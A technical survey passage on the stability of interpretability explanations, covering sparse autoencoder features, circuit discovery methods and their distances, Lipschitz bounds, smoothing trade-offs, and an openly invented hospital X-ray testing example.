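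Simpler autoencoders that use a penalty instead of a fixed k had almost no unstable features, but they rebuilt the states less accurately. Paulo and Belrose also found the penalty version more stable, whereas the TopK version did better in Song and colleagues' simulation. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features with a match in another run fell as the number of features grew, from 91.8% for 512 features to 87.0% for 4,096 and 54.5% for 32,768.

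All these shares depend on the threshold. A threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of almost 46 degrees. Suppose one dictionary has two perpendicular features and another has the same pair turned by 45 degrees. Each feature has a similarity of 0.71 with its partner, so the dictionaries agree completely at a threshold of 0.7 and not at all at 0.75. Both dictionaries describe the internal state (1, 1) perfectly, the first with two concepts that score 1 each and the second with one concept that scores 1.41.

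Gerasimov and colleagues think something like this explains much of the instability. Their unstable features rarely reappear individually, but as a group they span nearly the same directions in every run. Comparing the states that two explanations rebuild, instead of their lists of features, would give a distance of 0 in the example. That distance suits someone who wants to know whether the two autoencoders captured the same information, but not a user who reads the lists and sees different concepts.

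Another way to compare features is by their effects. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Karl Li (2026) removed a feature from a vision model, restored it, then removed its partner from another run. A pair passed if the difference between the two effects on the model's output was at most half the size of the first effect. In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of the pairs passed. None passed when Li assigned the partners at random. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though their encoder and decoder similarities both exceeded 0.7.

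Directions alone aren't enough because two features can point the same way but respond to different parts of an image. Li's formula for the mismatch at the edited layer takes this into account. It is

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine similarity of the directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of the features' scores across image patches, and r is the ratio of the overall size of the scores. A mismatch of at most 0.25 predicted the result of the full test correctly for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Whatever r is, the mismatch is at least 1 − (cρ)², so a pair can meet this limit only if cρ is at least 0.87. If c is 0.7, the mismatch is at least 0.51 even when both features respond to exactly the same patches. The usual threshold for calling two features the same is therefore far too lenient for anyone who wants to substitute one for the other.

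Matching a feature to several features instead of one barely increased the number of passes. In the setting with the highest pass rate, using a weighted combination of all the features in the other autoencoder raised the number from 1,790 to 1,852. Most of the failures therefore can't be explained by one autoencoder splitting a concept that the other represents with a single feature.

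## Distances between circuits

A Lipschitz bound is harder to apply to circuits than to attributions or concept scores. A circuit usually explains a model's behaviour on a whole set of prompts, so there is no single input to change. Each connection is also either in the circuit or out of it.

### From prompts to a circuit

A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, consists mainly of attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process each word's representation separately. A connection carries the output of one component to a later one. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers often use to study circuits, has 32,491 connections.

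In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat a circuit as a statistical estimate. One of their tasks is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Finding the circuit takes four steps.

1. Pair each prompt with a corrupted version that no longer points to the right answer, for example by replacing the second "John" with another name.
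2. Run the model on the original prompt, but give one connection the signal it would carry for the corrupted prompt. The change in the output is that connection's score.
3. Average each connection's scores over all the prompts.
4. Keep the connections with the largest averages.

The exact scores require separate runs for every connection and prompt, so most researchers approximate them with gradients. A common method, EAP-IG, adapts integrated gradients to connections. ACDC instead goes through the connections one at a time and drops each one whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold.

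### What the ratio would divide by

A Lipschitz ratio for circuits needs a distance between sets of prompts as its denominator. The simplest choice is the share of prompts that differ. Averaging does not make the ratio large under this distance, because if every score lies between 0 and 1, replacing 1% of the prompts changes any average by at most 0.01.

The cut-off in the last step can turn a small change in the prompts into a large ratio. Suppose a circuit keeps the 100 highest-scoring connections, and the next one is almost tied with the last of them. Replacing one prompt in 1,000 can make the two swap places. The old and new circuits then share 99 of the 101 connections that appear in either, so one minus the Jaccard index is about 0.02. Dividing by 0.001 gives a ratio of about 20. If replacing one prompt in 10,000 causes the same swap, the ratio is about 200. ACDC can magnify a small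 change further, because each removal affects the measurements that decide later removals.

The share of changed prompts also counts a reworded prompt as entirely new, so rewording every prompt gives the maximum distance of 1, the same as switching to an unrelated task. An earth mover's distance between the two sets, based on how similar the prompts are in meaning, would avoid this. In practice, researchers report how much the circuit changed without dividing by any measure of how much the prompts changed.

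Comparing the average scores before applying the cut-off would restore a bound. Another option is to make the selection more gradual. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer et al., 2026) mentions a method for vision models that uses random smoothing to certify that the choice of components stays the same after a limited number of edits to the dataset. A simple scheme with this kind of guarantee runs the discovery on many random subsets, each of which includes any given prompt with probability 1%, and records how often a connection is selected. Editing one prompt affects only the 1% of runs that include it, so the selection frequency changes by at most 1 percentage point. A connection selected in 90% of runs is therefore still selected in a majority of runs after any 39 edits.

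### Circuits for a single prompt

The circuit in Agarwal's paper explains how the model completes a single prompt, the one about Dallas, with "Austin". The natural denominator for the ratio is therefore the distance between that prompt and a slightly altered one, although the cut-off still causes jumps.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in six tasks, using five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Each circuit contained the top 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks. With EAP-IG, a median of 88.6% of the components in a prompt's circuit appeared in at least half of the circuits for the same task. When they selected individual neurons instead, the median was 3.9%.

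The circuits made of larger components were stable, but they were not very specific to their tasks. Circuits for different tasks also had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, and removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own. A method that selects nearly the same MLP blocks for every prompt could satisfy a tight bound while revealing little about how the model does any particular task. Removing a task's own neurons reduced accuracy far more than removing another task's, so the neuron circuits were task-specific even though they were unstable.

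Circuits differed more between discovery methods than between tasks. For the same task, the circuits found by EAP-IG and by relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal, had a Jaccard index of only 0.23.

### Structural and functional distance

A structural distance compares the circuits' connections. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 60 have 140 distinct connections in total, so their Jaccard index is 60/140, or 0.43, and their distance is 0.57. A large difference in size keeps the index low even when one circuit contains the other. For example, a circuit of 10 connections contained in a circuit of 1,000 gives an index of 0.01.

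A functional distance compares what the circuits do. To test a circuit, researchers run the model with the original signals on the circuit's connections and the corrupted signals everywhere else. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measure the result as

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty)),

where m is the average amount by which the model's raw score for the right answer exceeds its score for the corrupted prompt's answer. If m is 5 for the full model, −3 for an empty circuit and 3.4 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 6.4/8, or 0.8.

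One way to compare two circuits is to test each on the other's prompts. The two results may differ, because a large circuit can handle a small one's prompts while the small one fails on the large one's. Using the worse result makes the distance symmetric, but it can still violate the triangle inequality. Circuits A and C may both work on B's prompts, and B on theirs, while A and C fail on each other's. For a Lipschitz bound, it would be better to run all circuits on the same set of prompts and count how often two circuits' answers differ. This count satisfies the triangle inequality, but it treats two circuits as identical if they give the same answers on every prompt in the set.

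The distance between two circuits measured by their shared connections can differ greatly from the distance measured by their outputs. If a model has two separate routes to an answer and each is sufficient, the circuits made from these routes share no connections but give the same answers. Removing the last link from a chain of 100 connections leaves a circuit that has a Jaccard index of 0.99 with the original but no longer reaches the output.

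Something like the first case occurs in practice. Méloux and colleagues used two settings of EAP-IG on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for a task in which the model has to complete a year with a later one. The circuits had 28 and 10 connections and a Jaccard index of 0.086, so they shared only three. Yet their answers differed from the full model's on almost the same share of prompts, 19% and 20%. (They may have failed on different prompts.)

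Functional tests also depend on what counts as part of the circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared two tests. The strict one preserves only the selected connections, while a common looser one preserves every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. For one small circuit in Pythia-1.4B, an open research model, accuracy was 85 percentage points higher under the looser test. Two circuits may therefore look interchangeable under the looser test because of connections that neither contains.

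### New samples and new wording

Méloux and colleagues measured how much circuits vary when the prompts change. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, on the task with years, and on subject–verb agreement, where the model must choose a singular or plural verb. They changed the prompts by drawing 100 bootstrap samples (random samples with repeats) from the same dataset, generating new datasets, and paraphrasing.

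Their published averages cover different combinations of model and task, because they didn't paraphrase the subject–verb prompts. The last two columns use only the five combinations that all three tests share. The error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's.

| Change to the prompts | Published average Jaccard index | Jaccard index, same five combinations | Error, same five combinations |
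|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.56 | 0.43 | 38% |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 0.75 | 16% |
| Paraphrases | 0.80 | 0.80 | 15% |

Two bootstrap samples differ in about 52% of their prompts, counting repeats. Dividing the average structural distance of 0.57 by 0.52 gives a ratio of about 1.1. This is far below the ratio of 20 in the near-tie example, but it comes from a very large change to the dataset. A small change could have a much higher ratio.

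Méloux and colleagues interpret the table as evidence that individual connections fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism stays the same when the wording changes. But new and paraphrased datasets contain sampling noise too, so circuits from them should vary at least as much as circuits from bootstrap samples of the same size. A difference in set-up, such as dataset size, may explain more of the gap. On IOI, for instance, the error for Llama-3.2-1B was 66% with bootstrap samples and 15% with new datasets, which suggests that the circuits weren't comparable.

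A connection's score varies a lot across prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the exact score was often about half the mean, and with the original gradient approximation, EAP, it often exceeded the mean. When the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of about 10% of the mean, so connections whose true scores differ by less than that can easily switch order in the ranking.

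Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. This is much harder to achieve with small circuits, since two circuits of six connections that share five have an index of only 0.71. Most of their IOI circuits for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had fewer than ten connections.

Better scoring can reduce the noise. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in a connection's signal between the corrupted and original prompts by the average gradient along the path between them. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) proposes CEAP, which multiplies the change in each small step by the gradient at that step and adds the results. Suppose the signal rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path and then stays at 1, while the gradient is 4 in the first half and 0 in the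 second. EAP-IG gives 1 × 2 = 2, but CEAP gives 4 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 4, which is the actual effect on the output. The paper proves that when separate branches add up to the output, CEAP always ranks them by their actual effects, while EAP-IG may not.

They tested both methods on two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, with four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task. The circuits from CEAP overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG and were about equally faithful.

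Changes in sentence structure had a much larger effect than sampling. Wu and colleagues computed a circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small and found that the subject–verb prompts fell into two groups of templates whose circuits had almost no overlap. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find because people can express a task in countless ways.

These subject–verb templates are not paraphrases. The verb has to agree with the first noun in "The book from the shops" but with the last in "The books that the boy", so a model could reasonably process them differently. The IOI templates are closer to paraphrases because they are similar stories in different words, and Wu and colleagues also found different circuits for different IOI templates. This doesn't necessarily contradict the average of 0.80 under paraphrasing. Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts,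 while an average over a dataset can stay stable as long as the mix of templates does.

### Many circuits, and perhaps one mechanism

If two circuits for a task share few connections, the model may be using two mechanisms, or the discovery method may have picked different parts of a single mechanism. Makou and colleagues argue for the second explanation. In their main task, copying, the model reads a random sequence of words, sees its beginning again later, and has to give the word that came next the first time. They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. With ACDC, they extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, 75 in total.

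Circuits from different bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.76 in the smallest model and 0.37 in the largest. But the index for circuits from fresh prompts in the same band was only 0.013 to 0.032 higher, so most of the structural difference between bands was noise in circuit discovery.

To test the function, they started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those that ACDC had found in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the condition where ACDC had found the added connections and by 73.3 points on the others, which is 97% as much. This ratio ranged from 81% to 97% across the five models, so the supposedly specialised connections generally helped on the other conditions too. The ratios for subject–verb agreement were similar, at 94% to 99%.

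The circuits weren't fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for common words were right on 71.7% of the prompts with rarer words, while circuits for rarer words were right on 92.1% of the prompts with common words. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words.

They also checked that their tests can detect two mechanisms. They trained small transformers on a task in which the first word of the prompt determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or use a memorised table. In six of these models, disabling attention heads in the later layers damaged only copying, and disabling the MLP blocks there damaged only the memorised answers. The circuits for the two rules had a Jaccard index of 0.21, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

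Rai and colleagues tested a wider range of changes and reached a different conclusion. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, varying, for instance, whether an IOI sentence had two or three people, or whether the voice was active or passive. They then used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested it on related variants of the same task. In 43 of 136 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's variant. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did.

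One of their tasks lists objects in boxes and asks what a certain box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits also overlapped less when the objects' positions were further apart.

The seven pairs that failed both ways are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. A one-way failure is weaker evidence, because one circuit may contain the other's mechanism plus something extra. Rai and colleagues count a transfer as failed if the shortfall in faithfulness exceeds the sampling noise in the test prompts. This doesn't allow for noise in circuit discovery, so a second circuit discovered from fresh prompts of the same variant might also fail.

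They also mixed arithmetic prompts with prompts about boxes. The separate circuit for each task fails on the other task. In Llama-3.1-8B, the single circuit for the mixture had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as the separate circuits scored on their own tasks. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit contains only one mechanism, which complicates any comparison of circuits.

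The two papers mostly agree where their tasks overlap. Rai and colleagues also tested copying, and all nine pairs of variants worked in both directions. The failures they found came from changes in sentence structure, position or complexity, while Makou and colleagues changed only word frequency and kept the required computation the same. A model could plausibly use one mechanism for copying any word and several for identifying who gave what to whom.

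Structural overlap cannot settle the question.

| Circuits compared | Typical Jaccard index | Work on each other's prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Makou and colleagues, different word frequencies, largest model | 0.37 | Mostly |
| Makou and colleagues, copying and memorised answers | 0.21 | No |
| Rai and colleagues, successful pairs | 0.54 | Yes |
| Rai and colleagues, one-way pairs | 0.55 | In one direction |
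| Rai and colleagues, failed pairs | 0.45 | No |

The circuits for different word frequencies share less than the failed pairs do, yet they mostly do each other's job.

### Two analysts, one model

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, disputes that different circuits are interchangeable. Mahale asks whether two competent analysts would file the same statement about a model under the EU's AI Act. Mahale ran circuit discovery on GPT-2 small for the indirect object identification (IOI) task with 15,840 combinations of reasonable settings, 7,561 of which produced a usable circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers matter most and how many components take part.

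Two random combinations produced different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers (41% of the circuits), and the second most common attributed it to late layers (28%). The median Jaccard index between circuits was 0.04.

Much of this comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. In about 47% of the pairs, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other, so their index could not exceed 0.04. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the statements differed in 27.46% of pairs, against 42.30% for random circuits of the same sizes.

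The figure of 27.46% includes circuits with 5,000 or more connections, which all led to the same statement and account for about 40% of the equal-size pairs. Without them, the statements differ in about 45% of pairs. The advantage over random circuits also disappears between 500 and 2,000 connections, where random circuits touch almost every component and nearly always lead to the same statement.

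Mahale's reply to Makou and colleagues is based on comparing how the circuits function. The circuits agreed 60% of the time on whether they got a prompt right, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

A kappa near 0 doesn't quite prove this. The smallest circuits were right on about 51% of prompts, and many of them therefore barely reproduce the behaviour. The largest were right on about 95%. If two of the largest circuits make mistakes independently, their kappa is 0, even though both are right on about 90% of prompts. The results of Makou and colleagues may follow the same pattern. Their circuits for the four larger models were right on 88% to 96% of prompts. Independent mistakes alone would make pairs of these circuits agree on 79% to 92% of prompts, and the paper reports 78% to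 93%.

Repeating the discovery several times for each variant in the seven pairs that failed both ways would be a direct way to decide between the two sides. If circuits from the same variant work on each other's prompts but circuits from different variants don't, noise cannot explain the failure. Researchers could then disable the connections specific to one variant in the full model. If performance drops only on that variant, and disabling the other variant's connections affects only the other, the model uses different mechanisms, as in the test with copying and memorised answers. Mahale's comparison would need an additional filter for circuits of similar size that reproduce the model's behaviour well.

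### Visual and textual circuits

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) wrote matching image and text versions of five tasks, such as counting the bananas in a picture or in a list of words. They tested three models that accept both images and text, Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. They defined each circuit as a set of attention heads and individual neurons at particular positions in the prompt, so they could split it into three parts: the data (the picture or list), the question, and the last position, where the model produces its answer.

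The visual and textual circuits overlapped by only 18% on average, on a scale where 0% is the overlap of random circuits and 100% is a perfect match. The overlap was almost zero for the data, 12% for the question and 38% for the answer.

Nikankin and colleagues then swapped one part at a time between the two circuits. Swapping the question or answer parts had little effect on faithfulness, even though the circuits had few components in common there. Swapping the data parts greatly reduced faithfulness. A structural distance would therefore exaggerate the difference in how the model handles the question, while a functional distance would show that the difference lies in how the model reads the picture or the list. In a further experiment that supports this, feeding the later, more text-like representations of the picture back into earlier layers closed about a third of the accuracy gap between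 pictures and text.

Agarwal's cross-modal bound concerns far smaller changes than replacing a picture with a list, but the split by position suggests how to apply the bound to circuits. One would keep the picture, edit the question slightly, and compare the parts of the circuit at the picture's positions. In most such models, the picture comes first and its positions cannot receive information from later words, so the components there would compute exactly the same thing before and after the edit. Only their importance for the answer could change.

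A similar separation exists in CLIP. Żukowska and colleagues adapted ACDC to CLIP's image encoder and to an ordinary image classifier. Their corrupted input is the original photograph with the object removed and the gap filled with plausible background. They drop a connection if removing it barely changes the score for the right class. In CLIP, this is the image's score with a caption. Changing the caption doesn't affect the encoder's activity, but it changes which directions of the image's vector count towards the score, which can change the circuit. The cross-modal constant is therefore not automatically 0 for these circuits, although it is for SpLiCE's concept scores.

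They also found circuits for typographic attacks, in which a misleading word written on a picture changes CLIP's answer. Suppressing the activity that the word added along such a circuit made CLIP more resistant to the attack. Like the hospital marker stamped on X-rays, the written word is a small addition to the image that should change the explanation.

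## How much change to allow

A distance measures how much an explanation changed, but someone still has to decide how much change to allow. Agarwal's two bounds don't specify that limit, because they require only that suitable constants and tolerances exist.

### Some constant always works

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 different X-rays and its software gives each one a heatmap of length 1. Any two heatmaps are then at most 2 apart. If the two most similar X-rays are 0.5 apart, the distance between any two heatmaps is at most 4 times the distance between their X-rays. The bound therefore holds with L = 4 for any explanation method, even one that assigns each X-ray a random heatmap. The same reasoning applies to any finite set of distinct inputs with bounded explanations.

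Adding more images doesn't solve the problem. If each pixel has 256 brightness levels on a scale of 0 to 1, two different images are at least 1/255 apart. L = 510 therefore works for every possible image, as long as every heatmap has length 1 and the method always returns the same heatmap for the same image. If the tolerance is below 1/255, the bound holds even with L = 0, because no two different images are close enough to compare.

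The bound therefore rules something out only if someone fixes the constant and the tolerance before the test. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that claims about how a model works should be falsifiable, meaning that a targeted test could prove them wrong. No test on stored images could disprove "This heatmap satisfies some Lipschitz bound", but a test could disprove "L is at most 0.5 within a distance of 0.4". Lee and colleagues also want methods to find the same mechanism across runs and under perturbations, but they don't say how much variation is acceptable.

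### The number depends on the units

Storing pixels on a scale of 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides the constant by 255 for integrated gradients and SHAP, because distances between inputs grow by that factor while the scores, which are in units of the model's output, stay the same. A raw gradient is the change in output per unit of pixel value, so it also shrinks by a factor of 255, and its constant falls by a factor of 255², or 65,025. For f(x) = x³/3, the gradient's constant of 2.1 around x = 1 becomes about 0.00003, although the model and its explanation are no steadier.

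Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call their ratio unitless, but it is only unitless if the explanation and the input have the same units. The output's units matter too, since expressing a risk in per cent instead of as a probability multiplies the constant by 100. In a table, units also affect how much each column contributes to the distance between inputs. If weight is in grams and age is in years, the distance between two patients is almost entirely a difference in weight. Dividing each column by its standard deviation avoids this.

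Percentage changes, which Agarwal and colleagues use in their relative measures, depend on where the scale has its zero, though not on the size of the unit. A rise in body temperature from 37 to 38 degrees Celsius is 2.7%, but the same rise measured in Fahrenheit is 1.8%. A regulator who required "a constant of at most 1" would therefore also have to specify the units and any rescaling.

### Why a lower constant can be worse

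An explanation that is the same for every input gets a perfect max-sensitivity score. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) point out in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* that it also gets a perfect score on the 2018 ratio, however wrong it is. Such an explanation can even look slightly informative, as with a map in *There is More to Attention* that highlights the centre of every image. The paper's faithfulness test compares the effect of removing the most important pixels first with that of removing the least important first. On ImageNet, the centre map scored 1.26, a random map 0.02 and the best real method 8.69. The centre map probably scored higher than the random one because photographers tend to put the object in the middle.

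Correct explanations can also have a high ratio. Laugel and colleagues study counterfactual explanations, which show the user a similar input that the model would classify differently. Suppose a model treats a blood value between 3 and 5 as normal. For a patient at 3.99, the nearest boundary is 3, and for a patient at 4.01 it is 5. The explanation changes by 2 when the input changes by 0.02, a ratio of 100, but both explanations are correct. Laugel and colleagues conclude that a high ratio may simply reflect the shape of the model's decision boundary.

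A constant that is too low forces errors, as with the model f(x, y) = 3xy, and we can calculate their minimum size. For f(x) = x³/3, the gradient rises from 1 at x = 1 to 4 at x = 2. An explanation with L = 1 can change by at most 1 between these points, so its errors there must add up to at least 2, and at least one of them must be 1 or more. In general, if the true gradient changes by G between two inputs that are d apart, the larger error is at least (G − L × d)/2.

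Subhash and colleagues object to a fixed limit because it restricts how much the explanation can change even when a small change to the input alters the prediction. They recommend making explanations as stable as possible while meeting a required level of faithfulness.

How much error is acceptable depends on the explanation's purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola distinguish between using explanations to debug a model and using them to learn about what it models. An engineer who is debugging the model needs the true gradients of 1 and 4, so it makes no sense to set a limit below the model's own rate of change. Someone who uses the model to learn about a disease might prefer a steadier explanation, such as 2 and 3, if the rapid change comes from a quirk of the model. But if the disease itself has a sharp threshold, the steadier explanation would hide it.

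### Penalising only change that the model doesn't share

One way to address the problem of constant explanations is to compare changes in the explanation with changes in the model's output. *There is More to Attention* does this with local surrogate stability, a measure it credits to Xu-Darme and colleagues. The measure treats the attribution at an input as the slope of a linear approximation to the model. It constructs a second approximation in the same way at a neighbouring input, then divides the difference between the two approximations' predictions at the midpoint by the distance between the inputs. The score is the largest such value in the neighbourhood.

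With one feature, this value is the average of the two attributions minus the model's average slope between the two inputs. For f(x) = x³/3, the gradients at 1 and 1.1 average 1.105, and the slope between those inputs is 1.103. The difference is only 0.002, although the ordinary Lipschitz ratio is 2.1. An explanation that is always 0 has a Lipschitz ratio of 0 but differs from the slope by 1.1. The measure is therefore small for the gradients, which change correctly with the input, and large for the empty explanation. Because it depends on how well the attributions predict the output, it is partly a measure of faithfulness.

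It is less suitable for attributions that aren't slopes. On photographs of Mexican buildings, the average Lipschitz ratios of seven methods ranged from 1.76 to 13.5, but local surrogate stability was between 0.0019 and 0.0021 for six of them and 0.005 for Grad-CAM. Several of these methods build heatmaps from a transformer's attention weights, which measure how strongly parts of the image draw on one another. These weights aren't slopes, so the model's own slope, which is the same for every method, may dominate the score.

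### Whether smoothing costs faithfulness

Stability and faithfulness can also improve together. The model f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(100x) rises at an overall rate of 1, but its gradient swings between 0 and 2. At x = 0, the gradient is 2, so a linear estimate based on it predicts that a step of 0.5 will raise the output by 1, when the actual rise is about 0.5. Averaging the gradient over noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives almost exactly 1 everywhere, which is steadier and predicts the effect of steps of this size more accurately.

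Yeh and colleagues prove a general version of this for infidelity, the average squared error when an attribution predicts changes in the output. The infidelity of the smoothed explanation is at most

C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁)

times the average infidelity of the original explanation at nearby inputs. C₁ is small if the model responds to perturbations in much the same way at neighbouring inputs, relative to the size of the explanation's errors. C₂ is never above 1, and it is small if the errors at neighbouring inputs cancel out. With C₁ = 0.01 and C₂ = 0.5, smoothing reduces infidelity by at least 37%. The theorem allows C₁ to be as large as 0.71, but the formula is meaningful only below 0.25, where the denominator is positive.

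In Yeh and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, SmoothGrad reduced the gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet, infidelity fell only from 0.25 to 0.24 for the gradient multiplied by the input. Yeh and colleagues write that smoothing improved both measures in every case, but in two of the published pairs, the figures with and without smoothing are identical.

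Smoothing the gradient improved its scores but didn't make it more useful to people. Yeh and colleagues showed 16 people explanations of models that relied on either a picture or its caption, and asked which one the model had used. Participants were right 47% of the time with the gradient and 50% with SmoothGrad, no better than guessing, even though SmoothGrad had lowered infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38. They were right 88% of the time with an explanation designed to minimise infidelity.

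Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, found that smoothing can also make explanations less faithful without making them more stable, as SmoothGrad did for a cubic function. For f(x) = x³/3, averaging the gradient x² over noise of standard deviation σ gives x² + σ², so every explanation shifts by the same amount and the differences between explanations remain. For the exponential function, SmoothGrad can worsen both properties, because it multiplies the gradient by e^(σ²/2). With σ = 1, that factor is 1.65, which makes the explanation wrong and increases its Lipschitz constant by 65%. Smoothing therefore helps when the gradient fluctuates around a steady value, but not when the gradient changes because the function itself curves.

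Tadesse and colleagues propose choosing the trade-off explicitly. Their method chooses explanations to minimise a weighted sum of penalties, including one for departing from the true gradient and one for differences between the explanations of similar inputs. For the earlier example with gradients 1 and 4, if the penalties are the squared errors and the squared difference between the two explanations, equal weights give the explanations 2 and 3. Quadrupling the weight on stability gives about 2.3 and 2.7.

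Someone still has to choose the weights. Tadesse and colleagues cite user studies in which people did better with robust explanations when reasoning about "what if" questions, and with faithful ones when auditing a model for compliance. A weight penalizes large changes but doesn't rule them out, so the resulting explanations still need to be tested.

### Where the numbers can come from

The limit should be at least the distance between reruns on an unchanged input, because a lower limit would fail the method even when nothing has changed. One can also subtract this noise from the squared distance, because independent sampling errors add to it on average. If reruns are typically 0.10 apart and the explanations before and after an edit are 0.15 apart, the edit itself accounts for about √(0.15² − 0.10²), or 0.11. This works for averages over many edits but is unreliable for a single pair of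 explanations.

The limit should be well below the usual distance between explanations of unrelated inputs, which serves as a ceiling. If the heatmaps of two patients with pneumonia in different places are usually 0.6 apart, a limit of 0.6 would let a reworded note turn one patient's heatmap into something like another's. Measuring the ceiling also helps detect a method that gives every patient the same explanation, since its heatmaps are 0 apart even for unrelated patients. If the floor and the ceiling almost coincide, the method isn't telling patients apart and no limit can make it useful. For circuits, random circuits of the same size can serve a similar purpose.

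A quantile is often a better target than the worst case, which may depend on a single neighbour, or the average, which can hide serious failures. If 99 edits leave the explanation unchanged and one replaces it completely, the average change is only 1%. Requiring 95% of edits to stay within the limit directly caps the failure rate. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of edits violate the limit, one can test 124 random edits and accept at most two violations. This is enough for accidental rewording but not for attackers, who search for the rare edits that violate the limit.

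Models with several modalities also need a way to compare changes in images with changes in text. A shared embedding, in which one network turns every combination of image and text into a vector, puts both changes on the same scale. Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used one in *Visual Semantic Entropy* to study models' uncertainty about their answers. For each image and question, they made eight paraphrases of the question and eight copies of the image with random noise. On a set of questions that require general knowledge, the distance from the original pair (one minus cosine similarity) averaged 0.056 for the paraphrases and 0.012 for the noisy images. On three other datasets, paraphrases also moved the embedding at least four times as far as noise did.

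As Euclidean distances between unit vectors, the two averages are about 0.33 and 0.15, so the gap is closer to a factor of two. The gap also depends on how much noise the experimenter adds. Still, a single tolerance for both modalities would probably be a mistake. A tolerance of 0.2 would cover most of the noisy images but exclude most of the paraphrases, while 0.4 would cover the paraphrases but allow much stronger noise. People still have to judge whether the meaning stayed the same, because erasing a small tumour may move the embedding less than rewording a question does.

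### A worked example

Suppose a hospital wants to test the heatmaps that explain a model's predictions. The model reads an X-ray and a note and reports the probability of pneumonia. The explanation method uses random sampling, and the software colours the highest-scoring area of the X-ray. The numbers in this example are invented. The hospital makes the following decisions before the test.

1. Doctors collect rewordings of notes that keep the meaning, and technicians collect brightness changes that hide no finding.
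2. The input distance is the Euclidean distance in a shared embedding. The explanation distance is one minus the Jaccard index of the two coloured areas, so it runs from 0 for identical areas to 1 for areas that don't overlap.
3. The tolerance is 0.40 for the note and 0.20 for the X-ray, because 95% of the approved changes of each kind lie within these distances.
4. Reruns on unchanged inputs are at most 0.10 apart in 95% of cases. Heatmaps of patients with pneumonia in different places are at least 0.60 apart in 95% of cases. Radiologists who look at pairs of heatmaps find that they still point to the same place at a distance of 0.30, so the hospital allows a change of 0.30 at the tolerance.
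5. The coloured area may change by at most 0.10 + L × the input distance. To reach 0.30 at the tolerance, L has to be (0.30 − 0.10)/0.40 = 0.5 for the note and (0.30 − 0.10)/0.20 = 1 for the X-ray.
6. The test covers 124 patients, with one random change of each kind per patient. At most two violations of each kind are acceptable.
7. Covering the coloured area must lower the probability of pneumonia by at least 0.15 more, on average, than covering a random area of the same size.

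With the extra 0.10 in the fifth step, this is no longer a strict Lipschitz bound. Without it, a rewording at a distance of 0.05 would be allowed to change the coloured area by only 0.025, which sampling noise alone would exceed.

| | X-ray brightened or darkened | Note reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Constant L | 1 | 0.5 |
| Largest change allowed at the tolerance | 0.30 | 0.30 |
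| Violations among 124 patients | 1 | 9 |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

In one of the nine violations, the reworded note was 0.20 from the original, so the coloured area was allowed to change by at most 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20, but it changed by 0.55. For another patient, the distance was 0.36 and the limit 0.28, so the change of 0.22 was within the limit.

The heatmaps pass the faithfulness requirement, with an average difference of 0.22. They therefore seem to show what the model uses, but the hospital can't claim they stay stable under rewording. In four of the nine violations, the model's probability also moved by more than 0.10, so the model itself may need retraining. In the other five, the explanation method may be at fault, or the model may have reached the same answer in a different way.

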